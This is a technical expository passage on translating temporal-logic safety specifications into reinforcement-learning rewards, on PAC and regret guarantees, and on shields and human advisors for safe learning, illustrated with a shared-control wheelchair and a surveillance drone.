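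They then add a final state. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it jumps to the final state with probability 1 − ζ and continues as usual with probability ζ. The only reward is 1 for every step in the final state. Since a run never leaves that state, its long-run average reward is 1 if it reaches it and 0 otherwise. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually reaches it with probability 1, whether it takes them on every step or on every thousandth. In the second grid, the safe loop now scores 1 and the risky action scores less. In the first, going once and then resting scores 1.

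The remaining error comes from runs that take a few accepting transitions and then fail. After k accepting transitions, such a run has reached the final state with probability 1 − ζ^k, so it earns reward without satisfying the formula. Suppose one route has 20 accepting transitions and then gets stuck, while another satisfies the formula with probability 0.15 and otherwise has no accepting transitions. With ζ = 0.99, the first route scores 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, which is higher than the second route's 0.15. With ζ = 0.999, the first route's score drops to about 0.02, and the second route ranks higher.

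Because 1 − ζ^k is never more than k · (1 − ζ), a policy's score exceeds its true satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ) · f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term pattern. Let f_max be the largest such number for any policy that fixes one action per state, and let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of these policies and the next best. If

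(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ,

an inferior policy can't overtake the best one. So a suitable ζ exists for every finite MDP and every formula. However, f_max and δ both depend on the transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer who doesn't know these probabilities can't choose ζ correctly, and that people simply use a large default value. A large crash penalty has the same weakness.

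The exception is when some policy satisfies the formula with certainty. Any ζ between 0 and 1 then works, because only such policies can score exactly 1.

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, including both of their grids and two examples from Sadigh and colleagues, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities the learner found. In 19 of the 21 models, some policy succeeds with certainty, so the tests provide little evidence about the case in which the choice of ζ matters in theory.

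Even in the easy case, the choice of ζ can matter in practice. In one model, the wrong first action leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a place where the run fails, while the right one leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a place where it succeeds. With a small ζ, the learner rated both actions as equally good and chose between them at random, so it succeeded only half of the time. If the wrong chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, the wrong action scores 0.999999 instead of 1, and the 20,000 training runs in this experiment would hardly reveal the difference. But a very high ζ delays the reward. With ζ = 0.9999, a succeeding run takes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions to reach it.

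Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a translation to discounted reward that uses two discount factors. As Alur and colleagues summarise it, accepting states pay 1 − γ₁ and discount what follows by γ₁. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ₂, which is closer to 1. Take γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999. A run that is always in an accepting state scores 1, and a run that is in one on every tenth step scores

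0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999⁹) = 0.92.

With a single discount factor of 0.99, the second run would score only 0.10. Adding a second discount factor makes the frequency of success matter much less. But this guarantee also holds only for discount factors close enough to 1, and how close they must be again depends on the transition probabilities.

### What discounting rules out

Alur and colleagues asked whether a designer can do without such parameters. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions, formula and which propositions are true in each state. Without changing the MDP, the designer must find a reward that works for all possible transition probabilities.

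With discounted rewards this is impossible, even for "eventually reach the target". As with the robot arm that packs a box, a fast but risky policy can outscore a slow one that is certain to succeed. Let γ be 0.99 and let arrival pay 1, so that arriving after k steps scores 0.99^k. A fast route reaches the exit in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end, so its score is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. On a slow route, the wheelchair has a 1% chance of arriving at each step and can't get stuck. It arrives eventually with probability 1, after 100 steps on average, but its score is only

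0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.50.

Maximising the discounted reward therefore selects the route that fails one time in ten.

Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this case, since the slow route then scores 0.91 and the fast one 0.90. But a still slower route, with a 0.01% chance of arriving at each step, scores only 0.09. For any fixed γ there is a route slow enough to go wrong. The proof extends this idea to every possible way of assigning discounted rewards:

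1. Let one action lead directly to the target and another to a waiting state. Suppose at first that the direct action always works and that the robot can never leave the waiting state. Only the direct action reaches the target, so it must have a higher score than waiting, by some margin ε.
2. Choose a step t so late that all rewards after it add up to at most ε/2. Discounting ensures that such a step exists.
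3. Now change the probabilities slightly. At each step, the robot has a tiny chance of moving from the waiting state to the target, so tiny that it is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The direct action also fails with a tiny probability.
4. The scores have changed too little to reverse their order, so the direct action still has the higher one. But waiting now reaches the target with probability 1, and the direct action does so with a probability just below 1.

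The proof holds however the designer calculates the rewards, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof works for "never crash". If the designer knows the transition probabilities of a finite MDP and the goal is to reach a target, they can always choose a γ below 1 that is close enough to 1, because each policy's score approaches its probability of reaching the target as γ approaches 1.

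The long-run average reward can express both requirements without a parameter, but the reward function needs a little memory. For "reach the target", the reward is 0 per step before the first arrival and 1 per step forever after. A run averages 1 if it ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it doesn't. For "never crash", the reward is 1 per step until the first crash and 0 from then on. In both cases, the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the requirement, for every policy and all transition probabilities.

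The drawback of this exactness is that the satisfaction probability can jump when the model changes only slightly. A robot that stands at the edge of a pit and never slips satisfies "never fall" with probability 1. If it slips with a probability of one in a million at each step, it will eventually fall, and the satisfaction probability is 0. The expected discounted reward for staying up drops only from 1 to 0.9999 at γ = 0.99, if rewards are scaled so that a run without a fall scores 1.

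Alur and colleagues use this mismatch to prove a second impossibility theorem. This theorem allows the translation to change the MDP, as Hahn and colleagues do, provided each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old one. No such translation of "always safe" into discounted reward guarantees that policies with close enough to the best discounted score also have close to the best satisfaction probability.

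### Rewards with a memory

A reward machine is an automaton with finitely many memory states that sets the reward for each step. A rule updates the memory state after every step, and the reward can depend on that state. The average rewards for reaching a target and for never crashing each need only two memory states.

Alur and colleagues note that *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* specifies tasks by explicitly ordering policies or runs, whereas a formula is a compact description. Memoryless rewards cannot express some of these tasks. Suppose, for example, that a designer accepts "turn left at every junction" and "turn right at every junction", but no mixture of the two. If both policies are optimal under a memoryless discounted reward, then left and right are both optimal choices at every junction the robot can reach, so every mixture is optimal too.

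*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives further negative results for rewards without memory. Modal tasks concern what the robot could do, for example "always be able to get back to the start". LTL can't express that either, because a formula describes a single run and not the other runs that could have happened.

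For LTL itself, Le and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, give a very simple example. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once, which they write as

¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p),

where p means that the car is at the station. The car can stay on the road or drive to the station and back, and nothing is random. If it visits once and then stays on the road forever, its long-run average is the reward for one step of staying on the road. A car that never visits has exactly the same average. The two policies tie under every memoryless reward, although only one satisfies the formula, and knowing the transition probabilities makes no difference. The solution is a reward machine that counts the visits as none, one, or more than one, and pays 1 per step while the count is one.

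Memory isn't enough if a reward machine's only input is the list of propositions that are true at each step. Alur and colleagues prove this for formulas such as GF kitchen. A suitable machine must give a higher average reward when the robot is always in the kitchen than when it is never there. If the robot visits the kitchen once every million steps, it satisfies GF kitchen. But between visits, a machine with few memory states soon enters the same cycle it would follow if the robot never visited, so the average reward is almost the same in both cases. Suppose another route leads to the kitchen permanently with probability just below 1, and otherwise to a dead end. This route earns a higher average reward but is less likely to satisfy the formula. A machine with more memory can handle longer gaps between visits, but for every machine there is an environment where the gaps are too long.

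This theorem requires the designer to choose the machine before knowing the environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows the states and actions could build a suitable machine for each environment. Three years later, Le and colleagues proved that this is possible for every ω-regular requirement, meaning every requirement that a Rabin automaton can check, which includes every LTL formula. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. This result doesn't contradict the negative theorem because the new machines' input includes states and actions.

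The construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer first finds the groups of states in the product MDP where a robot can stay forever while passing the automaton's test. A reward of 1 for every step inside such a group does not ensure that the robot passes the test. Suppose the robot must return to the kitchen infinitely often, and from the hall it can either go to the kitchen or stay where it is. The hall and the kitchen form a group, but a robot that stayed in the hall forever would receive the full reward.

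So the designer also fixes one action for each state in the group, chosen so that a robot that follows these actions passes the test. For example, the robot goes to the kitchen from the hall and to the hall from the kitchen. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in the group, but if the robot ever takes a different action there, the reward is 0 from then on.

With probability 1, a run then averages either 1 or 0, and it satisfies the formula if it averages 1. A policy's expected average is therefore never higher than its satisfaction probability. Conversely, changing any policy to follow the fixed actions as soon as it enters a group gives it an expected average at least as high as its original satisfaction probability. The highest expected average therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that achieves the first also achieves the second. Similarly, a policy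 whose expected average is within 0.01 of the highest has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the highest.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine's memory must also contain every transition that has occurred so far. The known transitions determine the groups, and discovering a new transition gives a robot that has lost its reward another chance to earn it.

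This makes the general machine enormous. It needs only one more memory state than the automaton if the transitions are known, but otherwise it needs a memory state for every set of transitions that could have occurred. The smallest wheelchair model has 36,864 transitions, which form 2^36,864 sets, a number with more than 11,000 digits. A learning program would encounter only a tiny fraction of these sets. The wheelchair needs only a machine with three memory states that gives a reward of 1 for each step after safe arrival.

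### Extensions since 2025

Many learning methods require returning the robot to its starting point after every run, which is often impossible for a robot in service. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use long-run average reward so that a robot can learn in a single run without resets. They argue that discounting suits such tasks badly because the discount factor has to be very close to 1 to approximate long-run behaviour, which makes learning slow and unstable.

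Kazemi and colleagues' translation covers "absolute liveness" requirements, which no finite stretch of bad behaviour can violate. An example is GF kitchen (visit the kitchen infinitely often). In the basic case, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other. The usual product MDP can lose this property if the automaton enters a memory state that it can't leave, so they design reward machines that preserve it. They can also rank objectives lexicographically, with a formula first and an ordinary reward second.

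Safety requirements such as "never crash" are outside this class, because no later behaviour can make up for a crash. Kazemi and colleagues note that putting "eventually" in front of a formula gives an absolute liveness requirement. For "never crash", this gives F G ¬crash, which only requires the crashes to stop at some point, so a wheelchair that crashed a hundred times in its first week could still satisfy it.

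A learner rewarded only for complete success gets no reward for partial success. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore uses a version of LTL for finite runs in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "eventually" takes the highest value so far and "always" takes the lowest. The reward monitor gives the learner the current value at each step. Once a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives 0 or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run. In the paper's experiments, learners completed tasks at least as well as with true-or-false monitors, and better in some environments.

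However, a policy that maximises graded values may not maximise the probability of success. Suppose that waiting near the exit has a value of 0.8 per step. Trying to get through succeeds with probability 0.7, which gives a value of 1 per step from then on. Otherwise it ends in a crash, which gives a value of 0 from then on. Over a long run, the expected average is about 0.7 per step for trying and 0.8 for waiting, so the policy with the highest average value waits forever and never satisfies the formula.

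Rewards can also express requirements that LTL can't. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build reward machines that store numbers. In one of their specifications, a robot that has moved north some distance must next move south the same distance. If the distance can be any whole number, no LTL formula and no machine with finitely many memory states can check this. Their machines can, but may need infinitely many memory states.

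### How well the cited result supports the claim

Hahn and colleagues, whose work Cubuktepe and colleagues cite, show that taking rewards directly from a Rabin automaton can fail, as can giving the same reward for every accepting transition. They then supply a reward that does work, on a modified MDP with a suitable ζ, to let ordinary reinforcement learning handle temporal logic formulas. Their work therefore doesn't establish that rewards are insufficient in general.

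Later theorems support a more limited claim. If "reward" means a discounted reward that a designer must choose without knowing the transition probabilities, Alur and colleagues proved that it is insufficient even for reaching a target. If it means a long-run average of rewards without memory, the petrol station is a counterexample. But a long-run average of rewards with finite memory is also a reward structure, and Le and colleagues proved that it is sufficient for every LTL formula. The general claim had no proof in 2019, and it has been known to be false since 2024 if rewards with finite memory are allowed.

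Even the limited claim hardly applies to the wheelchair. The theorem about discounting holds only when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, whereas Cubuktepe and colleagues assume a complete model that includes the user. With such a model, a designer can calculate how close to 1 a parameter has to be, or avoid parameters entirely. Their own method provides a suitable reward. It reduces the formula to reaching certain groups of states that a run never leaves, and an undiscounted reward of 1 for entering such a group expresses that exactly.

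The translations from LTL and the theorems about their limits all treat the formula as an objective to maximise. The wheelchair study instead uses it as a constraint with a threshold β, and chooses the acceptable policy closest to the user's own. No reward can make that policy the only optimal one, even with unlimited memory, for the same reason that no fixed penalty can replace a limit on crashes. In the small MDP with β = 0.30, the repaired policy randomises between all available actions. Any reward that makes it optimal therefore also makes "always b and d" optimal, which reaches the target with a probability of only 0.16.

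## Can safety be guaranteed when the system has to learn?

Cubuktepe and colleagues can guarantee a satisfaction probability because they start from a complete model. A robot in an unfamiliar building usually starts with only its states and actions. It has to estimate the transition probabilities from experience, so any guarantee must allow for the chance that this experience was unrepresentative.

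Suppose that something hits a wheelchair parked in a certain corner with probability 0.001 per step. A learner that tests the corner for 1,000 steps will see no collision with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. In that case, it can't tell this corner from a perfectly safe one. But a wheelchair that stays there forever will eventually be hit with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying "never crash" is 0, whereas in a perfectly safe corner it would be 1.

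### What a PAC guarantee promises

A standard guarantee in learning theory is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses an accuracy ε and an error probability δ. After observing N transitions, the algorithm must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because a designer who doesn't know them couldn't tell when to stop.

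Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward, and their N grows only polynomially as the model gets larger or the demands get stricter. With γ = 0.99, rewards after step 1,000 carry less than 0.005% of the total weight. A risk too small to show up in the samples therefore makes little difference to the score. Alur and colleagues call such an objective robust, meaning that a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal in the true one. "Never crash" is not robust, as the earlier example of the robot at the edge of a pit shows.

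So discounted reward is easier to learn partly because its guarantee covers less. A learner can be within ε of the best discounted score and still choose the corner where a crash is certain in the long run.

### Why safety and reachability have none

Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements such as "never crash". Their proof uses two models that look the same for a very long time. In the wheelchair example, the models are two buildings, each with a parking place where the wheelchair starts and another that it can drive to but not come back from. In building 1, the starting place is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk of a crash at every step. In building 2, the risks are swapped. Parking in the right place satisfies "never crash" with probability 1 and parking in the wrong place with probability 0, so no policy is close to optimal in both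 buildings.

The argument uses a version of PAC in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every step and N limits how many of these may be bad. Suppose that an algorithm is guaranteed to output at most a million bad policies with probability at least 0.9, and that the risk of an accident is 5 in 100 million per step. In either building, the first 2,000,001 steps then pass without an accident with probability at least 0.9. So with probability at least 0.8, there is no accident and at most a million policies are bad, which means that most of the 2,000,001 policies are good for that building. But without accidents the buildings look identical, so the algorithm behaves the same way in both. It would have to output mostly policies for building 1 and mostly policies for building 2, each with probability at least 0.8. These outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to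 more than 1, and the guarantee can't hold in both buildings.

A larger N doesn't help, because there is always a smaller risk. The proof also works, with changes, for reaching a target, and the result extends to long-run average reward. So even with the reward machines that express every LTL formula exactly, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the best policy from a known number of samples.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, showed that an LTL formula can have a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. For example, "no crash in the first 100 steps" is finitary. "Never crash" and "eventually reach the exit" are not, because a run that has not crashed may still crash later, and a run that has not reached the exit may still reach it.

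Their proof gives a lower bound on the number of samples. A learner has two actions, one of which leads to the target with probability p per attempt and otherwise changes nothing. The other leads to a dead end with the same probability p. The learner doesn't know which is which. Until it has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible environments its guess is wrong at least half of the time. The chance of seeing neither transition in N attempts is at least (1 − p)^N, so an error probability of δ requires ½ · (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

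N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The bound holds even if the learner may try any action in any state, which a real robot can't do.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this problem, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the probability of learning a nearly optimal policy rose towards 1 as the number of samples increased. But the number of samples needed to reach a probability of 0.9 rose steeply as p fell, so someone who doesn't know p can't tell how much progress the learner has made.

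The obvious remedy is to use a finitary requirement, such as reaching the exit within 100 steps without a crash. This suits a wheelchair, since a user would hardly want a trip to last longer. It is less suitable for a drone that patrols for months, because a formula that covers the first 100 steps does not limit crashes after that. Another option is to learn a substitute for the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the translations with a parameter, such as Hahn and colleagues' ζ, in this way.

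### What restores a guarantee

A designer can have a PAC guarantee for all of LTL by knowing a positive lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If a parking place has an undetected danger, each step there reveals it with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing it for n steps is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Bringing this chance below 1% takes about 4,600 steps if p_min is 0.001, and about 4.6 million if p_min is one in a million.

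An engineer may be able to give a p_min for the wheels. Giving one is harder when the user is treated as part of the environment, because p_min must also cover the user's rarest command. Hardly anyone knows how rarely a particular person will push the joystick the wrong way when frightened. If the true probability is lower than the assumed p_min, the system will classify a place as safe too early.

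Some algorithms don't need p_min, but they guarantee no deadline. Le and colleagues proved that a learner can find an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit, solving a problem that Alur and colleagues had left open. The learner translates the formula into a long-run average reward and then works in rounds. In round k it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and an error probability of 1/k². As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted problem approaches the average one. The error probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the learner produces is optimal, but neither the learner nor the designer can tell when that round has come.

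Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result by guessing p_min. They consider only the task of reaching a target, because every LTL formula reduces to it in the product MDP. In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess for p_min, its target accuracy and its allowed error probability all to 1/2^k. At some stage the guess falls below the true p_min, and every stage from then on has a PAC guarantee. Among policies that fix one action per state, the accuracy later becomes finer than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy that meets it must be optimal.

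Le and colleagues prove that the policies get arbitrarily close to optimal, and also that they are exactly optimal from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues describe them as proving only the first of these, and say that their own result is stronger. They add a working program and a formula for when the policies become exactly optimal.

For a model with 10 states, four actions and transition probabilities in tenths, the formula gives a smallest possible gap of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, which the algorithm reaches in stage 366. In practice, the policy settled at its final success probability much sooner, at a median of stage 2 across nine standard test models. On one of them, a model of philosophers who share forks at a dinner table, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on that probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the policy was good long before the algorithm could show that it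 was. The tests vary in difficulty, though. For one model, the best possible success probability is reported as 0, which makes every policy optimal.

A regret bound limits the total loss during learning. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the regret after K episodes as

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K),

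where v* is the highest possible satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the learner uses one that succeeds with probability 0.6, the episode adds 0.3. They prove that, with high probability, the regret grows roughly like √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards 0. Unlike convergence in the limit, this lets a designer calculate when to stop.

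Their algorithm is optimistic. In each episode it does the following:

1. It computes, from the transitions so far, a range of plausible values for each transition probability.
2. It picks the values in these ranges that make success most likely, and the policy that is best for them.
3. It follows this policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline.

If the optimism was justified, the policy is good. If not, the run produces data that correct it.

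This guarantee also requires a known p_min, and the number of episodes can be enormous. The worst-case estimate for the deadline contains p_min raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states, four actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the average loss stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for more than 10²⁰ episodes. As with the reachability algorithm, performance in experiments is much better than the theory guarantees. On a grid world, the algorithm needed fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm for LTL. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a small average loss still allows occasional bad policies forever. A learner that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have a regret of at most √K.

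### Preventing harm during learning

All these results concern how good the learned policy becomes, and they don't limit the damage done during learning. In Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm, a learner that enters a bad state returns to the start and continues, so a single episode can contain many crashes. The algorithm is also optimistic and counts untried routes as safe, which makes crashes more likely. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a real wheelchair, which can't be reset after it falls down the stairs.

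Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most learning methods with guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Lagrangian methods, for example, need mistakes because they raise the penalty only after the policy has exceeded the limit.

A shield prevents mistakes by checking each action before the system carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. It blocks any action after which the system could no longer be guaranteed to satisfy the formula, and leaves the learner free to choose among the rest. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so an engineer can check it without understanding the learner's neural network. In all their test scenarios, learners with a shield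 performed at least as well as those without one, and in most cases they learned better.

In a random environment, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), by Jansen and colleagues, therefore calculates the probability that each action will lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and compares it with the probability for the safest available action. Suppose the wheelchair is next to the vacuum cleaner, and the probability of a crash in the next ten steps is 0.010 if it waits, 0.015 if it goes left and 0.300 if it goes forward. A shield that allows at most twice the lowest risk would block only "forward".

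One test of the shield used the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts, and another used a warehouse with several vehicles. The shield looked 10 steps ahead. The learner chose a random action 5% of the time to explore, so about 40% of ten-step stretches contained at least one random move (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A shield is most useful next to a ghost, where one such move can end the game, because it removes fatal moves from the random choices too. Looking only a few steps ahead kept the calculation manageable, but small permitted risks still add up. If each ten-step stretch carries a risk of 0.01, the probability of surviving 500 steps is 0.61. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work on shields with probabilistic guarantees.

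The main drawback of shields is that they need a model. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to supply at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. This is much less than a full model, since a shield for the wheelchair needs information about how things move but not about where the exit is or what the user likes. But it has to cover the rare events that a learner can't discover safely. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model for the shield, which can be no more reliable than the data used to learn that model.

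Other methods need only partial knowledge. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) compares its learner to a trainee helicopter pilot, who lifts off a little, lands at once, and hovers longer each time. The learner starts with limited knowledge of its own movements and immediate surroundings. It predicts which nearby actions could lead to a violation, avoids them, and widens the permitted region as its estimates improve. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible models and plans with it. This reduced violations during training but did not rule them out.

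*Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) gives a probabilistic guarantee that holds from the first episode. In its example, a drone has to complete a pick-up and delivery in every episode and can use any spare time to photograph areas of interest. The delivery is a temporal logic constraint with a time limit, and the photographs bring reward. The designer has to know which transitions are possible and which of them have at least a stated probability, but doesn't need to know the exact probabilities.

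At each step, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the probability of still completing the delivery in time. If exploring would push this bound below the required level, the drone heads for its next delivery point instead. Suppose the drone is one move away, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.7, and a failed attempt leaves the drone where it is. With two steps left, the delivery succeeds with probability at least 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and with one step left, at least 0.7. If the requirement is 0.9, the drone can spend a step on photographs when three steps remain but not when only two do. If the true probability per attempt is 0.9, two attempts would succeed with probability 0.99, so the drone is more cautious than it needs to be because the algorithm uses a lower bound in place of the unknown exact value.

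The time limit also helps Aksaray and colleagues give a guarantee in every episode, because by the end of each one the drone has either met the constraint or failed to meet it.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person may be able to recognise unsafe actions even if nobody can write down which actions are unsafe. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learner play Atari video games for four hours, ready to block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking, and the learner continued to train without the person.

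When the class of catastrophes was simple, the blocker prevented all of them without holding back learning. A learner without a blocker failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from older experience. Once the learner avoids catastrophes, it no longer encounters any, so it gradually forgets how to avoid them. A blocker that stays in place doesn't have this problem.

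Saunders and colleagues conclude that their scheme would not scale to more challenging environments because it would need too much human labour. As a rough illustration, suppose that a classifier needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, and that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The person has to watch 10 million actions. At ten per second, that takes about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. If dangerous actions are ten times rarer, it takes more than a year. The person also has to stay alert throughout, because a single lapse may allow a catastrophe.

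The classifier can also make mistakes. If it misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the learner attempts 1,000 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The learner may also attempt such actions more often if the ones that get through bring reward.

Later systems use the person's interventions as training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that records the start of each intervention as a negative reward, so that the learner avoids situations in which people step in, even if their corrections are not very good. Another method stores the corrections and trains on them together with demonstrations. Most of these systems still require the operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning program for these tasks and keeps the person as a last resort. This reduces the operator's work, but the second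 program is also still learning and can misjudge a danger it has not encountered before.

### Asking for help

The learner can also decide for itself when to involve a person. Kosoy starts from the "trap", a mistake that nothing can undo. Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. Behind one it earns 1 per step forever, and behind the other it is locked in and earns nothing. It also earns nothing while it waits outside. If each door is equally likely to be the good one, a robot that picks a door loses 0.5 per step on average compared with the best policy, and a robot that never picks loses 1. More time doesn't help, because the robot can only find out which door is good by going through one, and it can't leave if it chose the bad one. So no algorithm can bring the average loss down to 0, even with only two possible environments.

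The learner can solve the problem by asking one question of somebody who knows the building. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a learner that can delegate actions to an advisor in this way, without assuming that the environment is free of traps or that the learner can start again. The result covers a finite set of possible environments, each an MDP with finitely many states. The true environment must be in that set, which is a strong assumption for a robot that works with people. The advisor must know enough to avoid traps but doesn't have to be able to explain or list them.

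In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead multiply the probabilities that the learner's action avoids catastrophe in each round. The learner tries to maximise this product. A learner that is safe with probability 0.999 in every round has a high average, but the product after 1,000 rounds is 0.37, the same as for the wheelchair in the dangerous corner.

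"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" shows that in general a learner must either keep asking its mentor in a fixed share of all rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm that asks when a situation differs too much from those it has already asked about. Its rate of questions and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach 0 as the number of rounds grows, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning can handle and that what the mentor does in one situation carries over to similar ones.

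The guarantee is only that the learner will be safe relative to its mentor. If the mentor's choices lead to catastrophe in one round out of 1,000, a learner that imitates them perfectly does no better. The mentor also has to be available and answer in time, which is easier when a robot is choosing between two doors than when a vacuum cleaner is half a metre away.

In shared control, it matters who advises the system. The wheelchair's user decides where to go but is a poor mentor on how to avoid a crash. If the system treated every command from the user as expert advice, it would learn the errors it is meant to correct. An attendant or an engineer could be the mentor during training, as the person watching the Atari games was. The system would then learn which actions are dangerous, but it would still have to learn how the user behaves.

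## What happens when the human does not behave as modelled?

Li, Sadigh and colleagues point out in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* that the correctness of a system with a human operator depends on the operator's actions as well as on the automatic controller. The human policy h is part of the transition probabilities P_h(s'|s,a), which a planner uses to compute both the highest expected reward and the satisfaction probability. With a reward of 1 for safe arrival, the two are equal, so an error in h changes them by the same amount. A temporal logic guarantee therefore depends on the human model as much as an expected reward does.

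Consider a critical cell next to the vacuum cleaner, where steering at it causes a collision. Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest that the human might have a weight of 0.1 in such places. Suppose the machine steers at the obstacle with probability 0.02 and the user with probability 0.2. The joint probability is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038.

If the user misjudges the situation and always steers at the obstacle, the chance of a collision in each cell rises from 0.038 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. Over ten such cells, the chance of no collision falls from 0.962¹⁰, or 0.68, to 0.882¹⁰, or 0.28. The low weight on the user's input limits the extra risk in each cell, but the risks add up over a trip.

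Suppose that in every state the real user's action probabilities are within total variation distance ε of the modelled ones. If the human's weight is at most b, the blended action probabilities differ by at most b · ε in the same distance at each step, and the calculated satisfaction probability over T steps is wrong by at most T · b · ε. The same bound holds for the expected total reward if that total always lies between 0 and 1. For a trip of 14 steps with b = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.35, so a calculated success probability of 0.7 guarantees only that the real one is at least 0.35.

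The wheelchair study assumes that the user behaves consistently and does not adapt to the help. Real users get tired, gain or lose trust in the machine, and sometimes override it.

### Operators who get tired

If an operator's behaviour depends on fatigue, a designer can add fatigue to the state. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues did this for a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) and its journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016). The drone mostly flies itself between six waypoints. The operator points the camera and, at three of the waypoints, chooses the next road to follow.

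The model counts how many camera tasks the operator has done. The chance of a good picture is p for the first T tasks and f · p after that, where f is at most 1. p is higher for a more skilled operator and lower when the workload is high, which happens half of the time. After a bad picture, the drone circles the waypoint and the operator tries again.

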